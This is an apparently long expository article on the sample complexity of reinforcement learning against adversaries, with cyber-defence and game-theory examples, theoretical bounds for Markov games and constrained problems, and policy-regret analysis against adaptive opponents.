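# Reinforcement Learning Against an Adversary Who Cannot Be Practised Against: Sample Limits, Simulators and Their Risks

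## The learning problem and why a real adversary is hard to practise against

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher totals. Researchers have used the method to play board games, to make robots walk and to train programs that face a human adversary, such as a network intruder, an enemy pilot or a poacher. The method usually needs thousands or millions of trials, but a real adversary provides few and chooses when they happen, and the program's mistakes in them cause real losses. Developers therefore train the program against substitutes, but a program that beats a substitute may lose to the real adversary.

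One example is a program that defends a small company network. Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, set up such a network with eight machines: two public web servers, a time server, a database server, an internal web server and three workstations. Every five seconds the program receives an *observation*, which for each machine includes the number of new security alerts, whether the machine is running, and whether anything has touched a trap. The program then chooses an *action*, which can be to cut a machine off, reboot it, log more detail, plant a decoy or do nothing. It then receives a *reward*, a single number that falls when the attacker makes progress or legitimate users lose their connections. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a guide based on a workshop of 25 specialists, give typical figures: −2 when a machine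 is compromised, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for doing nothing.

One step of this interaction (a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation) is a *sample*. An *episode* is one complete encounter from start to finish, which in the eight-machine network means 100 steps, or about eight minutes. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. What the agent tries to maximise is the total of future rewards,

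G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a situation under a given policy is the average of G when the agent starts there and follows that policy.

The action with the higher immediate reward can have the lower value. Suppose an intruder holds one machine, the −2 penalty applies on every step the intruder holds it, ten steps remain and γ is 1. Doing nothing gives −1.9 a step, or −19 in total. Restoring the machine gives −3 on the first step, but if the intruder stays away, the other nine steps give 0.1 each, for a total of −2.1. If the intruder instead retakes the machine within one step every time, restoring it on every step gives a total of −30, which is worse than doing nothing. Which policy is better therefore depends on the attacker, even when the network and the rewards are the same.

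### Learning with and without predictions

Model-free learning improves a policy or its values directly from experience, without learning to predict what happens next. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in situation s. After each step it moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next situation. Basic Q-learning passes information back one step at a time, so the program may lose the database many times before it learns to give a low value to the first faint alert on a web server. The *sample complexity* is the number of samples needed to reach a stated quality of policy with a stated confidence. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) reports that most algorithms need millions of interactions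 in practice. At five seconds a step, one million steps on a single copy of the example network would take about 58 days of continuous running and include 10,000 intrusions.

In model-based learning, the agent uses its samples to learn to predict what happens next, then plans or practises inside those predictions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes such a model as an optional component that represents the agent's understanding of its environment. Du and Kiekintveld's defender repeats a cycle in which it plays one episode on each of eight copies of the network, then fits a *learned model* (also called a world model) to the stored records. It uses the model to generate imagined episodes and improves its policy on those, without touching a machine. A *simulator* also stands in for the real setting during training, but people write it by hand. Both learned models and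 simulators include an opponent as well as machines. A model fitted only to one attacker's intrusions predicts that attacker's habits and is based on no data about attackers missing from the records.

### Adding a second player

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning treats everything outside the agent as environment and assumes that the rules by which the environment changes stay fixed. For a network defender, as Hicks and colleagues point out, the environment includes the machines, the ordinary users and the attacker. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), objected that this requires other agents to be "fixed in their behavior". He borrowed a better model from game theory, the Markov game, which *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces to Shapley in 1953.

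A *zero-sum Markov game* is a multi-step contest between two players in which one's gain is the other's loss. In situation s, the first player chooses action a and the second chooses action o. These choices determine the reward R(s, a, o) and the probabilities of the next situation. The first player tries to raise the reward and the second tries to lower it. Network defence fits this model only roughly, since cutting off an innocent user hurts the defender without helping the intruder.

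In a game there is often no policy that does best against everyone. A *best response* is the policy that does best against one given opponent policy: against a player who always shows rock, it is to show paper. An *equilibrium policy* has the best guaranteed result against any opponent. For a one-step game it is the mixture of actions π that achieves

V = max over π of [ min over o of Σₐ π(a) R(a, o) ],

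and for rock, paper, scissors that means playing each a third of the time, for a guaranteed average of 0. Littman extended the rule to many steps by solving one such small game in every situation, with long-run values in place of R. The *exploitability* of a policy is how much worse than V it does against its worst opponent. With wins worth 1 and losses −1, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Playing rock half the time and the others a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

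Developers who lack a real opponent often use *self-play*, training the agent against current or earlier copies of itself. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that such agents are judged by their worst-case performance because nobody knows during self-play which adversary the policy will eventually meet. As Littman observed, the drawback is that this standard ranks a policy that can force a draw against anyone above one that beats some opponents heavily and loses to others.

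### Why real encounters are scarce and unsafe

Serious intrusions can unfold very slowly. Hicks and colleagues mention attackers who enter a network months or years before they strike, and episodes that long give a learner very few attempts to learn from. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) also notes that there is often only one instance of a real system, so a learner cannot follow the common practice of collecting experience from hundreds of copies at once.

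They also stressed that exploration on a real system always has consequences. A learner has to behave acceptably while trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In the example network, isolating the public web server early would stop the attack but drop users' active sessions, while waiting would leave the database open to attack. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists safety, cost and time as the general reasons why an agent often cannot interact freely with its real setting. An adversary makes the safety problem worse by looking for the learner's mistakes.

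Even when an intrusion occurs, it makes a poor sample because the intruder hides its methods. Du and Kiekintveld's defender never observes directly whether a machine is compromised or what the intruder has just done. An administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks exactly like reconnaissance. In a test network, the experimenters run both sides, so they can compute the reward correctly. Du and Kiekintveld also used the attacker's true actions as labels to train the part of their system that predicts the attacker. The owner of a real network has no such labels and may not learn for a long time that there was anything to penalise.

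Finally, each encounter also teaches the opponent. One of the two scripted attackers in the example probes for decoys by comparing a service's greeting with the expected one, trying a found password, and running a command on a newly captured machine. It withdraws at the first suspicious result. A defender that experimented with decoys on live attackers of this sort would show them what its decoys look like. In *SoK*, a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) list adversaries who adapt to evade detection among the features that break the assumption of a fixed world. Early samples may then describe an opponent who has since changed, partly in response to the sampling.

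Robots learning to walk share some of these problems, since falls damage them and they cannot practise faster than real time. Yet progress has been fast. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a four-legged robot learned to walk in two hours without a simulator. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, cut the time to 20 minutes with a model-free method. Two-legged robots are harder. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, got simulated humanoids to walk after 12 to 14 minutes' worth of samples and about 440 falls, but have not yet tried the method on physical robots. At 50 steps a second, 14 minutes is 42,000 samples. Collecting that many in the example network would take more than two days and about 420 intrusions.

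The robot and the network defender differ more in the kind of opponent they face than in the speed of the clock. A floor that trips a robot on Monday has the same friction on Tuesday, and it does not become more slippery because the robot has learned to cross it, so every fall remains good evidence. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, faced an opponent who could adapt when he worked on a wartime device to predict the path of enemy aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. According to Najafi (2003), introducing an interview with the historian Peter Galison, the device's success depended in part on the kind of enemy Wiener imagined at the controls. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes Wiener's 1950 question of whether the scientist's foe is "a contrary force opposed to order" or simply the absence of order. The network defender faces a contrary force, while the robot faces only the absence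 of order.

### The environment gap and the opponent gap

Two kinds of error can therefore spoil a policy trained on a substitute. The *environment gap* is the difference between simulated and real physics, networks, sensors and bystanders. The *opponent gap* is the difference between how the simulated and real opponents behave, including how they adapt. Hicks and colleagues make a similar distinction between simulating machines and simulating people, but they group ordinary users with attackers. Ordinary users fit better in the environment, since they do not choose their actions to defeat the defender.

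Engineers can measure the environment gap and narrow it. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a walking policy in simulation and ran it on a physical four-legged robot with no further training. Small errors in the simulator can still make a policy perform much worse. McFadden and colleagues trained a defender in a simulated 13-machine network where the defender always moved before the attacker. Its average score, where 0 is the best possible, fell from −17.2 to −72.7 when they reversed the order.

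Another experiment in the same simulator changed the attacker but not the network. A defender trained against an intruder who heads straight for the critical server scored −19.0 against that intruder and −104.1 against one who spreads through the whole network on the way. Part of that drop occurred because the spreading intruder is harder to defend against, since even a defender trained against it scored −61.0. The remaining 43 points are due to training against a different attacker. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) likewise reports a significant drop for every defender tested against an unfamiliar attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

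The cleanest demonstration is a much older experiment by Littman, who built a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid and trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used ordinary Q-learning and two used minimax-Q, his variant that assumes the worst about the opponent. Within each pair, one policy practised against an opponent that moved at random and the other against a learner using the same algorithm. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The rules never changed, so the environment gap was zero.

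| Policy in Littman's soccer game | Games won against random play | Against a hand-built player | Against its own trained challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, trained on random play | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained on its twin | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained on random play | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained on its twin | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |

The four perform about equally well against random play. Neither Q-learner wins a game against the challengers, largely because Q-learning settles on one fixed action in each situation and every fixed attack in this game has a perfect defence. Training against a twin had helped against the hand-built player, which Littman put down to luck, but it did not improve worst-case performance.

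A perfect simulator shows the consequences of every pair of actions, but not which action the opponent will choose. A more faithful copy of the company's servers cannot show this either, because the choice is not stored on the servers and the intruder may make it after studying the defence. Du and Kiekintveld's network runs real software with real vulnerabilities, which narrows the environment gap considerably. However, its two attackers follow scripts, and the experiments exclude attackers who learn.

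An exact equilibrium policy would remove the need to practise against the real adversary, since its guarantee holds whatever the opponent does. But the guarantee applies only to the game as written. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) starts from the problem that attackers acquire new actions, which no solution of the old game covers. Practical training also only approximates an equilibrium. Littman's better minimax policy should have broken even with its challenger but won only 37.5% of the games, and even very strong Go programs have lost to opponents trained to find their weaknesses.

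### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of study measures both gaps well. Theorems establish how many samples are enough, or the minimum that any method needs, for games that meet stated assumptions. Benchmark experiments measure how many samples particular algorithms use on tasks that anyone can rerun, but these tasks often have no opponent that adapts. Trials in emulated networks and real aircraft give direct evidence about the environment gap, but the opponents follow a script or have agreed to take part. Wildlife patrol records cover poachers who have strong reasons to avoid rangers, but the records contain only what the rangers found, and nobody can rerun a season under a different patrol plan.

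Deliberate attacks on a trained agent can prove that it has a weakness, but they give only a lower bound on its exploitability, since a failed attack may only mean that the attacker searched badly. Experiments on hedging train an agent for a range of possible opponents and test it on one it has not met. They can show how much this broader training protects the agent, provided the real opponent resembles something the experimenters thought to include.

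## Theory: how many trials learning needs when the opponent stays the same

If an intruder follows the same rule in every encounter, the defender can treat the intruder as part of the environment, like a server that crashes at random. The game becomes a single-player problem, and nothing the defender learns goes out of date. This is the most favourable case for learning against an adversary and the one theorists understand best, but learning still takes many trials.

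### Where the samples go

Suppose a defender saves the database only if it picks the right one of four actions ten times in a row, and its only reward comes at the end. A defender that acts at random succeeds on average once in 4¹⁰ episodes, or about 1,050,000. At just over eight minutes an episode, one copy of the eight-machine example network would take more than 16 years to run that many. Until the first success, every episode ends with the same score, so the learner cannot tell which actions are better.

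How much a learner can improve on random play depends on what it sees during each episode. If each observation shows whether the defence is still on track, a learner that tries untested actions needs at most 31 episodes, 30 to rule out the three wrong choices at each of the ten points and one to succeed. Random play would still need about a million. If the learner sees only the final result, even a search that never repeats a sequence takes about 524,000 episodes on average. Network defence is closer to the second case because intruders hide. Developers can add small rewards for intermediate steps, but those rewards reflect the developers' guess about what stops an intruder.

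When successes are common, the learner has to tell luck from skill. Suppose one plan wins 50% of encounters and another wins 55%. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. By that standard the number of encounters needed with each plan is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

The two plans together need 3,120 encounters. That is 18 days of continuous running on the example network, or 60 years for a company that suffers one serious intrusion a week. Halving the gap between the plans to 2.5 points roughly quadruples the count, to about 6,270 encounters for each plan.

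The noise grows when a reward depends on many actions. If each of 100 steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total reward has a standard deviation of 10. When a better action at one step raises the total by 0.5 on average, a learner that uses only totals needs about 6,300 encounters with each action to detect the improvement. A learner that could use that step's reward alone would need 63, because it wouldn't have to work out which action made the difference.

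Many modern methods use *policy gradients* to adjust the policy directly. After each encounter, they make the actions taken more probable in proportion to the reward that followed. On average this moves the policy in the direction that raises expected reward, but a single encounter gives a very rough estimate of that direction. Suppose a defender chooses between the 50% plan and the 55% plan by tossing a coin, and receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The true slope of expected reward, with respect to the log-odds of choosing the better plan, is 0.0125, while the estimate from one encounter has a standard deviation of 0.36. Averaging over about 840 encounters reduces the standard deviation to the size of the slope. With the standard correction of subtracting the average result from each reward, this takes about 400.

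Once the learner changes its policy slightly, those 400 encounters describe the slope at a policy it no longer uses. Basic policy-gradient methods discard them and collect a new batch, so a thousand updates would use 400,000 encounters. Reweighting the old records works only for small changes. The correct weight for a record is the product, over all its steps, of the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old one. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, that record gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and a few such records dominate the estimate. Q-learning avoids this problem because it learns from single steps, and what follows action *a* in situation *s* does not depend on why the learner chose *a*. It can reuse old steps for as long as the opponent behaves the same way.

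### The minimum for any method

Better algorithms remove some of this waste, but even the best possible method needs a minimum number of samples on the hardest problem of a given size, called the *minimax lower bound*. Theorists usually prove such bounds for *tabular* problems, in which the learner sees each situation exactly and keeps a separate entry for it. They also make the generous assumption that the learner can choose any situation and action and have a simulator return a next situation drawn from the true probabilities.

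In this setting Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, derived the first matching upper and lower bounds for estimating the values of actions. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph, prove that finding a policy whose value falls short of the best by at most ε takes a number of samples of order

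S·A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

where S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The product S·A appears because, in the worst case, a test of one action in one situation reveals nothing about any other. The ε² is the same inverse square as in the comparison of two plans. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that matter, and it equals 20 when γ is 0.95.

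The bound grows with the cube of the horizon because small errors about one step accumulate over many. To prove it, Chen and colleagues start from two almost identical problems. In both, the agent earns 1 a step until it drops out of a good situation, after which it can't return and earns nothing. With γ at 0.95 and ε at 0.5, the chance of dropping out under their formulas is 1.75% a step in one problem and 1.26% in the other. That difference of about half a percentage point raises the value from 15.0 to 16.1. By the statistical standard used above, a learner needs about 9,600 samples from each problem to tell the two apart. For a general horizon of H steps, the chance of dropping out is of order 1/H, and the difference in that chance between the two problems is of order ε/H². The number of samples needed grows as the chance divided by the square of the difference, which is H³/ε².

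If episodes have a fixed length of H steps and the rules may differ from step to step, the learner must learn H sets of rules, and the bound rises to S·A·H⁴/ε².

These formulas describe how the number of samples needed grows, but they leave the number itself very uncertain. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, found gaps in a 2013 proof of a lower bound and determined the number needed, up to a constant factor, for methods that fix in advance how often they sample each situation. For 1,000 situations, ten actions, γ of 0.95 and ε of 0.5, the explicit constants in their theorem guarantee a 75% chance of success after about 5.9 trillion samples. The constants in Chen and colleagues' lower bound establish only that 611,000 samples are too few. The formula without constants gives 320 million. A developer can rely on the theory to predict that doubling the horizon multiplies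 the number of samples needed by eight, but not to plan how many to collect.

The theorists' simulator can start from any situation, but on a real network the defender must wait for a breach before it can practise defending a breached database. Live learning is therefore at least as hard as learning with a simulator, and lower bounds proved for simulators also apply to it, as *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) notes. For tabular problems, Chen and colleagues show that a live learner whose total shortfall over K episodes stays within about √(S·A·H³·K) needs about S·A·H³/ε² episodes, or S·A·H⁴/ε² samples, which is the same order as with a simulator. The guarantee then covers only the situations in which episodes usually start. Such learners explore by optimism, treating an action as good until they have enough evidence against it. A network defender that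 learns this way could leave the database exposed a number of times to find out how bad the result is.

### Preparing for any opponent

A best response to one fixed intruder can fail completely against another, as Littman's soccer players did. An equilibrium policy protects against this, and theorists have also bounded how many simulated trials it takes to learn one. In each trial, the learner chooses the situation, its own action and the opponent's action, then sees the result. It needs a complete list of the opponent's B possible actions and a simulator that models their effects correctly, but no record of how any real opponent behaves.

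Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, analysed the most direct approach. The learner samples every combination of situation and the two players' actions equally often, records what followed, and computes the equilibrium of the estimated game. This takes on the order of S·A·B/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, which is the single-player formula with A·B in place of A. The result for policies requires a planner whose policies change only slightly when the estimated values do. For an arbitrary planner, the guarantee is worse by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 400 when γ is 0.95.

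The product A·B is the two-player form of the *curse of multiple agents*. If each player has ten actions, the learner must cover 100 joint actions in each situation, although the players have only 20 actions between them. With six players, there are a million joint actions and only 60 individual ones. Zhang and colleagues proved that the product is unavoidable if the learner must collect its samples before it knows the rewards, because rewards revealed later could make any pair of actions decisive. When the learner knows the rewards in advance, their lower bound contains only the sum A + B.

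*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) achieves scaling with the sum of the players' action counts, using an algorithm called Q-FTRL. The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the game and runs many rounds at each step. In each round, for every situation and each of a player's own actions, it draws the opponent's reply from the opponent's current policy and collects one sample. It updates a running value for each of the player's actions, then shifts probability towards those with higher values. The final policy is a weighted average over all rounds. Neither player needs a table of joint actions, and the samples concentrate on replies the opponent has some reason to choose.

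Ignoring constants and logarithms, about H³/ε² rounds are enough. Each round uses S(A + B) samples at each of the H steps, so the total is on the order of H⁴·S(A + B)/ε². Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the larger of A and B in place of the sum, so no method can improve on theirs by much more than a factor of two, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The table applies the formulas to a game with 1,000 situations, ten actions for each side and a horizon of 20. Here ε is 1, which is 5% of the largest possible total reward.

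| Problem and method | Order of samples | With the numbers above |
|---|---|---|
| One player, same rules at every step | S·A·H³/ε² | 80 million |
| One player, rules vary by step | S·A·H⁴/ε² | 1.6 billion |
| Two players, same rules, all joint actions sampled | S·A·B·H³/ε² | 800 million |
| Two players, rules vary by step, all joint actions sampled | S·A·B·H⁴/ε² | 16 billion |
| Two players, rules vary by step, Q-FTRL | S·(A + B)·H⁴/ε² | 3.2 billion |

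A simulator that runs 100,000 steps a second would produce 3.2 billion samples in about nine hours. The example network, at five seconds a step, would take about 500 years to produce as many. In this theory, learning against an unknown opponent takes a modest multiple of the samples needed against a known one, provided the learner can play both sides.

### Learning with and without a model

In a tabular problem, the simple model-based method of counting outcomes and then planning is optimal in the number of trials it needs, up to logarithmic factors. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proved this for slightly modified versions of the method, at every sample size down to the point where no method could find a useful policy. The result holds even though a full model is much larger than a table of action values. With 1,000 situations and ten actions,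 the model contains ten million probabilities, while the table contains 10,000 numbers.

It works because planning does not need each probability to be accurate. With γ at 0.95 and an ε of 2, the formula gives 2,000 draws for each situation and action, or two for each possible next situation. That is far too few to estimate 1,000 probabilities accurately, but it can be enough to estimate the average value of the next situation, because many of the individual errors cancel.

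Plain Q-learning keeps only a running estimate of that average. Chen and colleagues report that the number of trials it needs grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 20 times the minimum at a horizon of 20, and that this is a limit of the algorithm itself when there are at least two actions. The cause is that its update uses the maximum of the estimated action values. If ten actions are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. Q-learning uses that figure as the value of the situation and passes the error back to earlier steps.

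*Variance reduction* largely solves this problem. The learner periodically uses a large batch of samples to compute a reliable reference estimate, then uses new samples only to learn small corrections to it. Model-free learning then needs only the minimum number of samples for any ε up to 1, although no known model-free method achieves this when ε is much larger. Model-based and model-free methods can both come close to the limit in a tabular problem because they extract the same averages from the same samples. In these problems, a model mainly saves the learner from collecting new data when the task changes. For example, the learner can use Zhang and colleagues' estimated game for many reward functions with only a logarithmic increase in samples, so a company that revised the cost of downtime would not have to sample again. Larger savings must come from models that generalise between situations,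 which tabular theory excludes, and only experiments can measure those savings.

### The price of forbidding violations

A defender usually has limits as well as a goal. A *constrained* decision problem adds a second reward, and the policy must reach a threshold on its total. Suppose the second reward is 1 for every step on which ordinary users stay connected. With γ at 0.95, its discounted total can be at most 20, and the company requires at least 18.

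Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compared two versions of the demand. If the learned policy may miss the threshold by up to ε, the problem takes no more samples, in order of magnitude, than one without a constraint. If it may not miss at all, the number becomes

S·A / ((1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε²),

and they proved a matching lower bound. Here ζ is the slack, the amount by which the safest possible policy exceeds the threshold. If the safest policy scores 19, then ζ is 1 and the need rises by a factor of 400, from 80 million samples to 32 billion. Lowering the threshold to 15 would raise ζ to 4 and cut the need to 2 billion.

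The increase comes from the safety margin. A learner that works from estimates must aim above the threshold to be sure of meeting it, and aiming higher reduces the primary reward. When there is little slack, each unit of margin can reduce that reward by up to 1/((1 − γ)ζ) units, which is 20 units in the first example. To lose no more than ε, the learner must estimate the constraint to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ, or 0.05 in that example. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of this error, which produces the additional factors. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a lower bound with the same 1/ζ² factor for problems scored by their long-run average.

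Those results concern the policy that training produces. Violations during training happen inside a simulator and hurt nobody. For live learning, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the total violation over K episodes, with a leading term of √(S·A·H³·K). For the 1,000-situation problem, that term takes 80 million episodes to fall to an average of 1 per episode. The measure also adds up all episodes before comparing them with the limit, so an overcautious episode can cancel a harmful one in the total, even though it does little for the users who lost service earlier.

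*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) presents an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps the expected cost of every episode within set limits. It does this by mixing exploration with a policy already known to be safe. If the maximum cost of an episode is 100, the safe policy's average cost is 3 and the limit is 5, the learner can at first explore with a probability of at most (5 − 3)/(100 − 3), or in about one episode in 49, because any untested action might incur the full 100. It can explore more often as it learns which actions are harmless. Because the guarantee covers only expected cost, an exploratory episode may still far exceed the limit. The learner also needs a figure for the safe policy's average cost, which for a network defender depends on the intruder.

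### Structured problems and the worst case

Real problems can be much easier than the worst ones a mathematician can construct. A walking robot's sensors can produce more combinations of readings than any table could list, so under a tabular formula, learning to walk would require an almost unlimited number of samples. Yet the simulated humanoids in *STRIDE* learned to walk from about 42,000 samples.

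One reason is that good and bad actions often differ by much more than half a percentage point. Distinguishing a plan that wins 75% of encounters from one that wins 50% takes about 55 encounters with each, compared with 1,560 if the better plan wins 55%. Another reason is that situations resemble one another, so what is learned in one applies in many.

Theorists can express some of this structure by limiting the policies that the learner considers. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound of order C/ε², where C is the largest number of different situation–action pairs that the permitted policies could reach at a single step in the worst deterministic problem. The total number of situations does not appear in the bound. For a company choosing among 20 written response plans, C is at most 20. To choose a plan within 5 percentage points of the best win rate (ε = 0.05), the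 company needs about 8,000 encounters, ignoring constants and logarithms, regardless of how many machines are in its network. When there are infinitely many permitted policies, *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* adds a second term, which grows with the number of situations in which the policies can make independent choices.

So the objection is right about S·A, but the number of trials still grows as 1/ε². The guarantee for the smaller number of trials is also weaker, because it compares the learner only with the best of the 20 plans, and all 20 may be poor.

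An adversary can also remove much of the helpful structure without adapting during the contest. The hard cases in the proofs are pairs of problems that look almost the same but require different actions. Nobody deliberately puts a walking robot in such a case, but an intruder has a reason to make an attack look like routine administration. A learner that generalises from the many harmless port scans in the example network will then wrongly treat the few that come from an intruder as harmless.

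## Theory: opponents who adapt, and learning from old records

When an intruder changes tactics after each failed attack, some of the defender's experience goes out of date. A good policy also becomes harder to define. Every policy has a definite average reward against a fixed opponent, but when the opponent reacts, the reward also depends on what the defender did before and how the opponent responds to the change in policy.

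### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Theorists score learning during live play by *regret*, the reward the learner missed compared with a benchmark. In ordinary regret, also known as external regret, the benchmark is the fixed policy that would have done best against the policies the opponent actually used. Let πₜ and μₜ be the policies of the learner and the opponent in episode t, and V(π, μ) the average total reward when they meet. Over T episodes,

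regret = max over π of Σₜ [V(π, μₜ) − V(πₜ, μₜ)].

If regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes T, the learner's average shortfall per episode against the benchmark does not shrink. If regret grows as √T, the average shortfall shrinks as 1/√T, and reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes.

Suppose a defender can watch one of two servers, A or B, each week, and an intruder attacks whichever server the defender left unwatched the week before. A defender who watches A for 100 weeks loses B almost every week. The ordinary regret is about 100, because watching B would have stopped the attacks. But if the defender had watched B from the start, the intruder would have attacked A instead, and the defender would have lost just as often.

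*Policy regret* corrects this by letting the opponent react to the benchmark policy too:

policy regret = max over π of Σₜ [V(π, fₜ(π, …, π)) − V(πₜ, fₜ(π₁, …, πₜ))],

where fₜ is the opponent's rule for choosing a policy in episode t, given everything the learner has played so far. If the only alternatives are always watching A and always watching B, the defender's policy regret is about zero. If the defender could also have tossed a coin each week, it is about 50, because the coin would have stopped half the attacks.

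Minimising ordinary regret can make both sides worse off. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 0.6 a round and mutual defection gives 0.2. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move cooperate for ever, but each has large ordinary regret, because defecting would have brought a higher reward if the other player had kept cooperating regardless. Players who reduce their average ordinary regret to zero end up defecting.

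*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses a less demanding benchmark, the value of the equilibrium policy, which does not require the learner to exploit a weak opponent. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, give the example of someone who plays rock for the first half of a long match and paper for the second half. Equilibrium play averages zero against this opponent, while always playing paper wins half the games and draws the rest. However, a learner can reach the equilibrium value against any opponent. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, point to an existing algorithm that does so with regret that grows only as √T. In a zero-sum game, the hardness results below therefore limit how well a learner can exploit an opponent, but they do not prevent it from securing the equilibrium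 value.

### When reactions make learning hard

Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that policy regret can grow in proportion to T against an opponent with unlimited memory. Their proof uses an opponent whose later behaviour depends only on the learner's first episode. For example, suppose an intruder uses a stealthy attack from then on if the defender opens with plan A, and a noisy attack otherwise. Every plan stops 20% of stealthy attacks, while plan B stops 80% of noisy ones. A defender who opens with plan A stops about 20 of the first 100 attacks. Its ordinary regret is zero, since no plan does better against the stealthy attack, but its policy regret is 60 and rises by 0.6 with every further attack. The proof can build the opponent around the learner's most likely opening, which is a fixed property of the learner because it knows nothing before the first episode.

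The problem remains even when the opponent has no memory, if it can still change policy between episodes. In another of their constructions, the opponent ignores the learner and works through a sequence of policies fixed in advance. The learner sees the opponent's moves but not which policy produced them. With 50 situations, four actions for the learner and ten opponent policies, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of 4¹⁰/ε² episodes, or about a million divided by ε².

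Learning can stay hard even when the opponent reacts only to the learner's current policy and always reacts to the same policy in the same way. Suppose the learner chooses one of four actions at each of ten steps, which gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible plans. The opponent plays a move that rewards the learner if the learner follows one secret plan, and a move that gives no reward otherwise. The learner cannot infer the reply to one plan from the reply to another, so it may have to try them all. Seeing the opponent's policy after each episode does not help, because that policy is the same for every wrong plan.

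To rule out such opponents, Nguyen-Tang and Arora add a condition they call *consistency*. If two of the learner's policies agree on what to do in a particular situation at a particular step, the opponent must reply to both in the same way there. In a game with ten situations, ten steps and four actions, the learner has 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies but only 400 replies to learn. Policy regret then grows as √T, with a leading term of order

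√(H⁵·S·A²·B·T),

with the same symbols as in the earlier bounds. If B is also four, reducing the average shortfall to 1, out of a possible total reward of 10, takes about 64 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The known lower bound is that of an ordinary single-player problem, about 40,000 episodes. At five seconds a step, that range runs from 23 days to a century.

If the opponent remembers the last m policies rather than only the current one, the learner must know an upper limit on m and change policy rarely. After each change, it discards m − 1 episodes while the opponent adjusts. The guarantee also weakens when some situations are rare, because the learner seldom sees how the opponent replies in them.

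Nguyen-Tang and Arora defend consistency by arguing that a self-interested opponent gains nothing from arbitrary replies. But an opponent who plans ahead can have good reason to break it. For example, an intruder on a web server may head for the database if the database is lightly guarded, and for the workstations otherwise. The intruder's best move on the web server then differs between the two cases, even though the defender's policy there is the same. The theory allows small departures from consistency, but the penalty grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

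*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) replaces consistency with smoothness and allows the learner to see only part of the game, as a network defender does. It assumes that the opponent follows a fixed reaction rule with limited memory, and that small changes in the learner's policy cause only small changes in the opponent's reply. It also assumes that a few steps of observations are enough to reveal any error in the learner's model of how the game works.

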